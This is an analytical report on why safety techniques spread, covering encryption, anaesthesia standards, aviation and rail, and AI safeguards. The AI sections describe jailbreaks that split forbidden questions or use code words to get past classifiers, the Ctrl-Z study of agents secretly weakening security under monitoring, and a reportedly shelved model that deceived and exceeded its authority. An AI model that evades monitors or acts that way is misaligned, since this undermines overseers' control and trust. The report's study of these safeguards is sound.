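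| Date | Encrypted page loads in Firefox | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | below 30% | Surveillance disclosures from June 2013 |
| Start of 2016 | 39% | Free automated certificates a few weeks old |
| January 2017 | about 50% | First browser warnings, on pages asking for passwords |
| About 2020 | about 80% | Chrome warnings on every unencrypted page from July 2018 |
| Late 2025 | about 80% | – |

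In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, that showed how much internet traffic the agency collected. Yahoo made encryption the default for its email in January 2014, and other large companies encrypted more of their services. These companies could afford certificates and engineers whatever the price, so the disclosures probably explain much of the growth in encryption before 2016. The disclosures did little to help small-site owners who could not spare a day to install a certificate.

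The clearest evidence for the effect of cost comes from 2016, when the share rose by about 11 percentage points before browsers began their new warnings. After that, the effects of cost and warnings are hard to separate. A "Not secure" label beside a site's address could drive visitors away, so it changed b while Let's Encrypt was lowering c. Free certificates also made the warnings easier to justify, because browser makers could tell site owners that the remedy was free. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had helped found Let's Encrypt.

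The worldwide share of page loads that use HTTPS has barely moved since about 2020, although Let's Encrypt certificates are still free. In the United States, the share is close to 95%. Since the price is the same everywhere, something else must explain the gap between the United States and the rest of the world, such as older equipment or governments that want to read traffic. The number of sites using Let's Encrypt rose from 492 million to 762 million in a year, according to ISRG (2025), but many of the new sites probably get few visitors, so they barely change the share.

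### Running costs of safeguards in deployed AI

The best-documented AI safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those on forbidden subjects. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first practical version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

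A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that used far less compute. Attackers had learned to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code words. The team first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that read both together, which caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then added a small classifier to screen all traffic and send only the suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one.

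The largest remaining saving came from a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The model already computes this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needed about 20,000 times fewer operations per word fragment than a small separate model. The probe now screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it.

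| Version | Computing (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Users' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt 2025 design uses about as much computing as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Refusals fell by about a third in the table's closer comparison. The larger drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the change because it compares a small sample from one year with a month of traffic from another. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, so a biologist may notice refusals that most users never see.

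The last figure for weaknesses depends on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Finding that attack took 30 hours, but the testing took an estimated 1,736 hours of human effort in total, nearly a year's work for one person. Each new design needs new testing, but the amount does not grow with the number of users. Users should notice little delay, because the classifiers check an answer while the model is writing it.

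Monitors for AI agents cost more. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20%, about as much as Anthropic's first classifiers did. Anthropic's experience suggests that this cost can fall a long way, but OpenAI has already made one of the main savings by screening with cheap detectors before it uses larger systems. Monitoring an agent is also harder than spotting a question about weapons, because an agent can spread misbehaviour over hundreds of steps that each look harmless.

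### The cost of scalable oversight

Developers have published far less about the cost of other scalable oversight methods. Debate takes several times as much computation as a plain answer. If two AI systems argue for three rounds, they make six model calls, and the judge makes a seventh. The judge also has to read everything the debaters wrote. A developer could afford this for a few important decisions but not for every line of code its agents write.

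Debate could also require more computing from the honest side than from the dishonest one. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that finding the mistake is computationally impractical. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version in which the honest side needs only about as much computing as its opponent. Their proof depends on assumptions about the question under debate, and it does not give the cost of running the method in a real product.

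A few studies have measured the loss of capability. In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues gave AI agents system administration tasks and tested a defense against agents that secretly tried to weaken the computer's security. When a step looked suspicious, their method had the agent generate the step again and compared the versions. This cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 7%, and honest agents completed about 5% less of their work. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a developer could make a system's reasoning easier to check by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. They called the extra computing and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax".

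People still have to check what the AI systems flag, and the cost of that work depends on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would need more than 200.

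### Cheaper AI labour and the race to release

Optimists argue that AI systems do most of the work in scalable oversight and are quickly getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. AI systems can also check flags that people now check, and do some of the research needed to make oversight methods reliable. A method that is too expensive in 2026 might therefore cost very little in 2028.

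Cheaper computing does not by itself make oversight a smaller share of a developer's costs. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running agents and both become ten times cheaper, monitoring still adds 20%, and the developer will probably run far more agents. The share falls only if a cheaper monitor can check the same work. Anthropic did this with classifiers by reusing the model's own computations. It may be harder with scalable oversight, because a weak monitor may not understand what a much stronger model is doing.

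A more serious objection is that the main cost is delay. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in yearly revenue and spends $10 billion on computing for its customers and $5 billion on computing for its own agents. Classifiers that add 0.8% to the customers' computing cost would cost it $80 million a year, and monitoring that adds 20% to its agents' computing cost would cost $1 billion. If extra safety tests also delayed each new model by a month, and the developer lost 10% of that month's sales to rivals, it would lose $250 million per release, or $1 billion a year with four releases.

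On these invented but plausible figures, delay costs as much as monitoring and far more than classifiers. If monitoring became cheaper by the same factor as the classifiers, it would cost about $35 million, and delay would account for almost all the cost of being careful. A developer that had refused to wait a month would still refuse, much as Londoners did not install free alarms.

Cheaper AI could shorten some of the delay, since AI systems can run many tests at once, overnight. But outside investigators still need days or weeks to judge the results, and a failed test can mean retraining the model. Faster progress also shortens a new model's lead over its rivals, so each week of delay uses up a larger share of it. A month's delay uses up a twelfth of a one-year lead but a quarter of a four-month lead.

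## Champions inside firms and professions

Even when a firm can easily afford a safety technique, someone inside has to argue for it and keep arguing after the first refusal. Free smoke alarms similarly did little good in London homes where nobody installed them. Donald Bateman championed ground proximity warnings, which he had working years before the FAA required them. The influence of such people is hard to measure because they usually appear alongside other causes of adoption and often write the history afterwards.

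### What the job involves

Donald Schön brought the word "champion" into management research with *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963). He wanted to know why inventors had so much trouble selling truly new products to the US military, even when they worked in military laboratories. He argued that organisations resist ideas that upset their routines, and that a new idea fails unless somebody takes it up and risks their own reputation on it.

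A champion of a safety technique usually starts by collecting evidence from inside the organisation, because managers discount accidents that happened elsewhere. This raises the firm's estimate of Δp in the adoption rule. The champion then has to find money, often from someone else's budget, and allies who can persuade their own departments. Many champions also write the rule that colleagues will follow, so that the technique stays in use after enthusiasm fades. Champions also take on the career risk. A manager who approves something that slows the work is blamed at once, and nobody gets credit for an accident that never happens, so it helps if someone else has already put their reputation behind the decision.

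Much of a champion's work is persuasion. *Changing hearts and minds*, a 2024 article on how championing works, describes champions as showing colleagues why a technique matters to the organisation's own aims and expressing confidence that it will succeed. According to *Raising Radicals*, which drew on a sample of Fortune 1000 firms, champions tended to come from top management when a project was expensive and visible. A hospital doctor can champion a monitor that costs a few thousand dollars, but stopping a large AI training run for six weeks probably takes a chief executive.

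### How strong the evidence is

Researchers have studied champions most in health care, where the evidence that they help is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Santos, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care*, found 35 quantitative studies that tried to isolate the effect of a champion. Most recorded only whether a champion was present. Seven measured whether whole organisations took up a new practice or technology, and five of those linked champions to greater uptake. Results for uptake by individual doctors and patients, and for patients' health, were mixed or too few to judge.

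Santos and colleagues counted champions as effective if at least 60% of the relevant studies showed a significant benefit. Five of the seven studies did (71%), but if only four had (57%), they would have called the evidence mixed. This method also ignores the size of each effect. And a well-run hospital may be more likely both to have champions and to adopt new practices, so a link between the two does not prove that champions caused the adoption. Santos and colleagues also summarise an earlier review that covered randomised trials in nursing homes, which avoid this problem. Three of those trials suggested that champions may help staff follow guidelines, but the reviewers had low confidence in the result, and the champions were only one part of a larger package.

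Other reviews found the same gaps. In *Champions to enhance implementation of clinical and community-based interventions in cancer*, 54% of the studies had no data on what the champion achieved. *Implementing collaborative practices in healthcare settings using champions* covers 41 articles, mostly from single sites, and attributes most of what helped or hindered champions to the organisation around them. That fits the history of anaesthesia, where the champions worked in an unusually helpful organisation.

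### Anaesthesia and the fear of lawsuits

In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues interviewed 47 anaesthetists there about things that had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. In 1978 they published an analysis of 359 preventable incidents, of which 82% involved human error and only 14% outright equipment failure. Breathing tubes came loose, and anaesthetists changed gas flows by accident or picked up the wrong syringe. Badly designed equipment often made these mistakes easier. The study gave the profession a reason to examine how anaesthetists monitored their patients, and it drew on near misses, which other industries mostly failed to use. Cooper later helped to found the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

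Malpractice costs made anaesthesia safety urgent. From the mid-1970s American patients won very large awards after anaesthesia accidents, and insurance premiums rose. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anaesthetists at Harvard's teaching hospitals made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payments. In 1982 the ABC television report *The Deep Sleep* said that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. The figure was not absurd, since one estimate for the 1970s put deaths from general anaesthesia in the United States at about 5,000 a year.

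Ellison Pierce, a Harvard anaesthetist, was already collecting reports of such deaths. He worried most about anaesthetists putting the breathing tube into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe and noticing too late. Pierce had institutional support that few champions get. As president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, he set up a committee to write standards of care. He also became the first president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which began work in 1985 and published a newsletter that spread the argument to the rest of the profession.

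### The Harvard standards

The push at Harvard came first from its malpractice insurer, CRICO. In the mid-1980s James Holzer, who ran loss prevention there, told the hospitals' chiefs of anaesthesia that their losses were excessive and asked them to deal with the causes. Insurers elsewhere were mostly defending lawsuits harder and lobbying for limits on damages. Cooper tells this story in a PSQH letter, *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, and gives the chiefs much of the credit for agreeing.

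The chiefs appointed a committee with Cooper among its members. Its chairman, John Eichhorn, reviewed claims that the insurer had already settled or tried. The most common problem was that nobody had monitored the patient closely enough. The committee therefore wrote a short list of what every anaesthetist should do for every patient, and the hospitals made it compulsory in 1985. The ASA adopted a similar national list in October 1986.

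| Requirement | Harvard, 1985 | ASA, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist in the room throughout | Required | Required |
| Blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes | Required | Required |
| Continuous tracing of the heartbeat | Required | Required |
| Oxygen analyser on the anaesthesia machine | Required | Required |
| Alarm for a disconnected breathing tube during mechanical ventilation | Required | Required |
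| Measuring carbon dioxide in the patient's breath (capnography) | Not required | Encouraged |
| Pulse oximetry | Not required | Encouraged, then required from 1989 |

Most anaesthetists already followed the practices in the upper part of the table, and the committee chose them partly for that reason. Cooper says it wanted a standard that colleagues would find palatable, to set the precedent that the profession could require anything at all. It left out the oximeter because it expected influential older anaesthetists to resist a new device they thought unnecessary. The disagreement over this decision nearly split the committee. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which published the committee's list, reports that the resistance never came. The committee had either overestimated its colleagues' stubbornness or avoided resistance by leaving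 out the one item they would have opposed.

The national committee had more practical reasons for encouraging the two new monitors rather than requiring them. Eichhorn (1987), writing at the time in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, mentions their high price, doubts about how consistently they performed, and too few machines to meet the demand a requirement would create. Pierce expected supply to catch up quickly, and predicted that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country. The ASA made oximetry compulsory the following year. Congress, by contrast, had set the deadline for train control before railroads could buy the equipment.

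The committees called their lists "standards of care", a stronger term than "guidelines". The choice had legal force because courts already judged doctors mostly by their profession's custom, which the profession had now written down. Eichhorn says that an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored the standards and injured a patient would be certain to lose in court. For that doctor, s in the adoption rule rose towards 100%. A government agency might also have stepped in if the doctors had done nothing. Thomas Hornbein summarised the Harvard paper for the foundation's newsletter in Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. He noted that pressure to control costs and guarantee results could lead outsiders to impose their own rules, and praised Harvard for responding from within.

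### How much credit the champions deserve

Oximeters were already selling well when standards first required them. Champions cannot be credited with those early sales, because the device spared anaesthetists much worry and cost hospitals little compared with one large malpractice award. The standards probably mattered most for doctors who would otherwise have held out and for hospitals that needed a reason to put oximeters in every room.

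Japan offers a rough comparison. Takuo Aoyagi worked out the principle of pulse oximetry there in 1974, and Japanese anaesthetists had a committee on operating-room safety from 1976. But the first trial device did not become a product, and Japanese hospitals later imported American versions. In *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry*, Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues (2021) blame a lack of business, clinical and academic interest in Japan. They credit the American spread to academics' foresight and media attention as well as good engineering. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists published its own monitoring guidance in April 1993, six and a half years after the ASA. By then it also had a scandal at home to respond to, as two patients had died in 1987 at a Kyushu hospital where builders had mixed up the oxygen and nitrous oxide pipes.

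The comparison shows that a good invention and a safety committee were not enough for adoption. But American doctors also faced far more lawsuits, so it cannot establish that American champions made the difference. Miyasaka and colleagues also acknowledge that the accounts come largely from Aoyagi's friends and colleagues, writing from memory.

### Nearly universal use and little proof of benefit

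In a 2006 paper in *Anesthesiology*, Frederick Cheney and colleagues used malpractice claims that the ASA had collected from insurers to examine how fast the monitors spread. In claims for death or permanent brain damage, anaesthetists had used pulse oximetry, capnography or both in 6% of cases in 1985 and in 70% in 1989. Claims are a poor sample of all operations but a consistent one, and a rise of 64 percentage points in four years is very large for a safety technique.

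The same paper found no sign that the monitors had reduced the worst injuries. Death and brain damage made up a shrinking share of all claims from 1975 to 2000, but the decline began a decade before the monitors arrived and did not speed up afterwards. There is some evidence that the monitors helped, because injuries that began with a breathing problem, which they detect, became less common, while injuries that began with the heart or circulation became more common. The share of claims could also hide a benefit, since it would not change if the monitors prevented mild and severe injuries in the same proportion.

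A large trial also failed to show the expected gain. Danish researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government, reports that doctors with oximeters detected more episodes of low oxygen, but that deaths in hospital and complications after surgery did not differ. The researchers also surveyed the anaesthetists, and 80% said they felt more secure with the device, which supports Cooper's guess about why it sold.

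The Danish trial was far too small to settle whether oximeters prevent catastrophes. Between 1976 and 1988, the Harvard hospitals recorded 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in about a million operations on fairly healthy patients, or roughly one in 91,000. At that rate, the 10,400 or so patients without oximeters in the Danish trial would have suffered about 0.1 accidents, so the trial could not have shown a benefit even if the device prevented every one. By the usual statistical rules, a trial would need more than four million patients in each group to detect a halving of that rate. The Danish trial is better evidence against a large effect of oximeters on common complications.

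Harvard's own record looks more encouraging but is also inconclusive. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after Harvard introduced the standards in mid-1985. At the earlier rate, the hospitals would have expected three or four in that time. Islam and Auerbach report that the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be luck. A later review that Eichhorn cites added more patients and found a more than fivefold drop. But the Harvard standards did not require an oximeter, so even a real improvement might have come from doctors staying in the room and paying attention.

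Eichhorn puts more weight on insurance. Premiums for anaesthetists at his own hospital fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991, and he notes that insurers don't cut premiums out of charity. But premiums follow claims, which can fall because written standards make careful doctors easier to defend. Better training and safer drugs also arrived in the same years.

In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), which Cheney helped to write, anaesthetists reviewed claims from 17 insurers and judged that extra monitoring could have prevented the harm in nearly a third of the 1,097 cases with enough information. However, they knew that each patient had been harmed. Cheney and two colleagues showed in 1991 that knowing the outcome can affect such judgements. They gave anaesthetists pairs of cases that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and the reviewers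 were much more likely to approve of the care when the injury was temporary.

Adoption therefore reflects how many people wanted a technique or were required to use it, and it can be a poor guide to how much harm the technique prevents. Oximeters reached nearly every American operating room with very little proof of benefit. Saws that stop when they touch a finger reached few workshops, although government estimates of their benefit were large. Oximeters may well save lives, but nobody will run a better trial because few anaesthetists would agree to work without one.

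### Where champions fail

Unlike the Harvard chiefs, most champions can't make rules. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals between the rocket's segments, that a failure could kill the crew, and that the company needed a dedicated team to fix the problem. The company formed one, but its members had trouble getting materials and attention. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued against launching the shuttle *Challenger* the next morning because cold made the seals stiff. Thiokol's managers first backed them but reversed the advice after NASA objected, and Boisjoly had no power to overrule them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard, and NASA then had the joint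 redesigned.

Champions also leave, or their employers move them. Six of the eight nurses trained to help colleagues use electronic bedside charts at an Australian hospital were moved off the ward during the four-week trial, according to *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services*. OpenAI lost two champions in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left within days of each other. The year before, the company had set up a team under them to work out how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, the central problem of scalable oversight. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He went to Anthropic to work on the same problem.

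A champion may win inside one firm and still fail because competitors do not follow. In 1955 Robert McNamara, who ran Ford's main car division, offered seat belts and padded dashboards on the 1956 models and built an advertising campaign around safety. Chevrolet advertised its styling and engines, and outsold Ford. Ford dropped the campaign within months, and people in Detroit said for years that safety doesn't sell. They may have been wrong, since by some accounts customers ordered the belts faster than Ford could get them, and Chevrolet had a popular new engine that year. But the belief discouraged other champions, and American carmakers did not have to fit belts to every new car until 1968.

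A champion in a profession has an advantage over one in a firm. Pierce's standards applied to anaesthetists at every American hospital at once, so no hospital lost money by following them, whereas McNamara could speak only for Ford.

### OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's delay

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also too willing to go beyond what a user asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether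 it stayed within its authority and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not establish who made it. The case is still more impressive than most promises about safety, because the model was nearly ready to sell and a competitor could take advantage of the delay. OpenAI's staff had already built the tests, which were themselves a safety technique, and made them part of the release process. The case also shows that tests matter only if somebody can act on the results, since here, unlike at Thiokol, a bad result stopped the launch.

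Anthropic's delay came from the top of the company. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted to protect its model weights, the files that contain a finished model, from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), more than 100 technical staff moved from building more capable models to alignment and related work, and some product launches were also delayed.

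Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, though six weeks is a short time in most industries. He said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may explain the rise, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

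Amodei denied that a specific incident caused this delay, but incidents had shaped his thinking. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and the fact that AI systems were speeding up the building of their own successors. He urged every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to them. A champion at the top of a company can make changes there in response to an accident elsewhere. That did not happen in aviation when United's warning about the Dulles approach never reached TWA.

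### Whether rivals copy

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of how one careful firm can change the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. In the adoption rule, a safety practice that attracts scarce engineers raises b, the firm's other gains. This mechanism is plausible in an industry where firms compete fiercely for a small number of people.

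The essay's account is based on Amodei's own experience, and he has an obvious interest in it. Some outside evidence supports it. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 tying its safeguards to how dangerous its models became, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed the next May. However, governments were asking for such policies in the same months, and a policy document is much easier to copy than a working monitor.

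In his commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the thezvi newsletter, finds the recruiting story appealing but worries that it could mislead, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic might name a practice they hardly care about. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws its rivals into that race as well as the one over safety. If the standard at the "top" is still too low, he argues, running both races is a bad trade-off, especially since a company can set an example from second place. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives up money to do the right thing. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether other companies will slow down. By early December, only a few days after the essay, no rival had announced a matching delay.

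### Resignations and outside evaluators

A champion who can't win inside the company can leave and complain in public. Jacob Coxon did so in 2026, before Anthropic went public, and said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that two senior colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade, but said current models posed little danger. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, named commercial pressure as one reason developers keep going.

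The protest drew responses from the British politician Darren Jones, who called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and from Anthropic, which said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and would support a lawful way for companies to slow down together. But the complaint was about speed. Marks was best placed to say whether Anthropic was leaving oversight methods unused, and in the remarks City AM reports he did not say that it was. A resignation also removes the employee most likely to have pressed for a method, as OpenAI's experience in 2024 shows.

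A newer arrangement places outside evaluators inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six people from METR now have this access, and that the company can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential material and ask for publication delays. These terms are better than those the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had.

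Evaluators can find out things that a company might prefer to keep quiet. ABC News reported that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. That estimate is awkward for a company promising to slow down. METR's October test of OpenAI's monitoring may also have sped up the expansion of that monitoring, which the company had already begun after the break-in. Evaluators differ from champions in that they can report a missing method, but their reports don't oblige anyone to adopt it, and the company can end the arrangement unless a law requires it.

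### Supervision methods that insiders got adopted

Most public evidence about safety staff at AI companies concerns product delays, which are easy to see because customers and investors are waiting. A company may adopt a new way of checking an AI system's work without announcing it, so the public record probably understates how often insiders succeed.

The clearest partial success is a critic model that OpenAI's researchers described in June 2024. They trained a version of GPT-4 to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and people who reviewed code with its help did better than people working alone 60% of the time. Leike, who had just left OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. OpenAI said it was starting to add such models to the process in which human trainers grade its AI's answers. In late 2025 it described an automatic code reviewer from the same line of work, which its own engineers and outside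 customers were using. This is scalable oversight in daily use, and it appeared without a lawsuit, a mandate or a known accident. It also finds bugs that programmers already want to fix, so the researchers did not have to persuade anybody to accept a loss.

Monitoring agents' written reasoning is harder to argue for, because it mainly guards against rare misbehaviour. OpenAI was already using it on much of its internal work before July 2026, so someone must have argued for it successfully, though public accounts do not identify a champion or explain how the decision was made. OpenAI began monitoring its internal evaluations only after the break-in.

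Anthropic's classifiers came closest to the path that anaesthesia took. The company's 2023 policy committed it to stronger safeguards before it released a model that might help somebody make a weapon. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, so it switched the classifiers on. The rule, which staff had written before the product existed, overcame the usual reluctance. But classifiers mostly detect dangerous requests from users. They don't show whether a developer's own agents are misbehaving when no customer is involved.

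The November measures are harder to judge. Gangwar reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones. This gives staff time to check the model, but if the checks are weak, the delay would mostly cost money. The 100 or more staff who changed jobs might produce better methods, though nobody could know that by early December. There is no well-documented case of insiders getting a developer to rely on debate, or on any other method for judging work that people can't check themselves, before deciding whether to release a model.

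Developers could still work in the same order as the anaesthetists. The Harvard committee read its own accident files, wrote down a minimum that most colleagues already met, and left the disputed device for a later revision. A first standard for AI agents could require a monitor on every run that can reach the internet and someone on call with the power to stop the run. OpenAI says it already does something close to this. But the anaesthetists belonged to one profession whose standards courts took seriously, and their insurer held the claims from nine hospitals together. Safety researchers at AI companies have no professional body that can bind their colleagues at rival companies, and each developer still holds its own incident records.

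## How fast adoption followed once a driver appeared

Large American airliners had ground proximity warnings about a year after the crash that prompted their adoption, while railroads took twelve years to finish installing train control. The table compares the cases with known dates, roughly in order of response time, with all periods in years. Near-complete adoption means full legal compliance, or about 90% of users where no law applied.

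| Technique | First workable version or recommendation | Driver | Near-complete adoption | Waiting period | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning | NTSB recommendation, 1972 | Dulles crash, December 1974 | December 1975 | 3 | 1 |
| Pulse oximeter | Aoyagi's report, 1974 | Practical monitor on sale, 1983 | About 1988 | 9 | 5 |
| Fire suppression in cargo holds | NTSB recommendation, 1988 | Everglades crash, May 1996 | March 2001 | 8 | 5 |
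| Automatic couplers | Janney's patent, 1873 | Safety Appliance Act, March 1893 | August 1900 | 20 | 7 |
| Collision avoidance | Search after the Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | Cerritos collision, August 1986 | December 1993 | 30 | 7 |
| Positive train control | NTSB recommendation, 1970 | Chatsworth crash, September 2008 | December 2020 | 38 | 12 |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Federal reactor study, 1975 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Early 1990s | 4 | About 13 |
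| Airbags in new cars | Patent application, 1952 | Passive-restraint rule, July 1984 | September 1997 | 32 | 13 |
| Air brakes on freight trains | Improved Westinghouse brake, about 1887 | Safety Appliance Act, March 1893 | Between 1903 and 1910 | 6 | 10 to 17 |
| Home smoke alarms | Battery prototype, 1964 | Mass production, 1975 | About 1990 | 11 | 15 |
| Web encryption | Netscape's browser, mid-1990s | Free automated certificates, December 2015 | Not reached (about 80% in 2025) | About 20 | Over 10 |
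| Flesh-sensing table saws | SawStop, 1999 | None strong enough | Not reached | 27 so far | – |

In the ten cases that reached near-complete adoption, the median wait for a driver was ten years, and adoption then took a median of about nine. A long wait did not lead to quick adoption. The three techniques that waited 30 years or more for a driver then took 7, 12 and 13 years to spread.

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers estimate how likely a reactor is to have a serious accident by listing the combinations of equipment failures and operator mistakes that could cause one and adding up their probabilities. A 1975 federal study found that small leaks and operator mistakes added more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had planned for, and Three Mile Island was an accident of that kind. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not ask every plant to search for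 its own weaknesses until November 1988. Nearly all utilities used probabilistic risk assessment to do so, and most had finished by the early 1990s, about four years after the request and 13 years after the accident.

### How the counts change with other dates

The 38-year wait for train control is counted from the October 1970 recommendation. The wait is 39 years if counted from the Darien crash that prompted the recommendation, and 18 if counted from 1990, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the NTSB put automatic train control on its first list of most wanted improvements.

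The end date is also debatable. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) certified that every railroad's system met the technical requirements. In August of that year, Schanoes, the former railroad manager, had objected that the systems would not fully do what the law described. He wrote that in most circumstances they would slow two colliding trains to 20 miles an hour or less but not prevent the collision, and that a dispatcher could still send a train into a work zone. By his standard, the response was incomplete in 2020.

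For collision avoidance, 1956 is an early date from which to measure the delay, because nobody had a workable device then. GAO's *Air Safety* dates the first industry devices to the 1970s, and *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that the FAA narrowed its work to the transponder design in 1974. Counting from 1974 shortens the wait from 30 years to 12. The first commercial units flew in 1990, more than three years after the Cerritos collision, so under the strictest definition, which counts only from commercial use, there was no delay before the collision.

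The response to the Cerritos collision took seven years, or six if counted from the law of December 1987 and less than four if counted from when airlines could buy the system. GAO's account suggests that the law changed little. The FAA had already proposed a similar rule in August 1987, and on its expected schedule large airliners would have needed the system by about October 1991, slightly earlier than the December 1991 deadline Congress set. Piedmont Airlines had also ordered 81 units one month before the law passed. The collision is therefore more likely than the law to have been the driver.

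(Kuchar and Drumm put the original deadline at the end of 1992. The text of the law, which an FAA document quotes, allowed 18 months to certify the system and 30 more to install it, which comes to the end of 1991.)

The choice of driver changes how the years divide between waiting and response, but not their total. The oximeter took about 14 years to go from Aoyagi's report to general use in American operating rooms. If the driver was the practical monitor of 1983, nine of those years were waiting and five were response. If it was the professional standard of 1986, the split is twelve and two. When historians disagree about what caused adoption, the total is safer to compare.

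### Why a new safety feature takes decades to reach most cars

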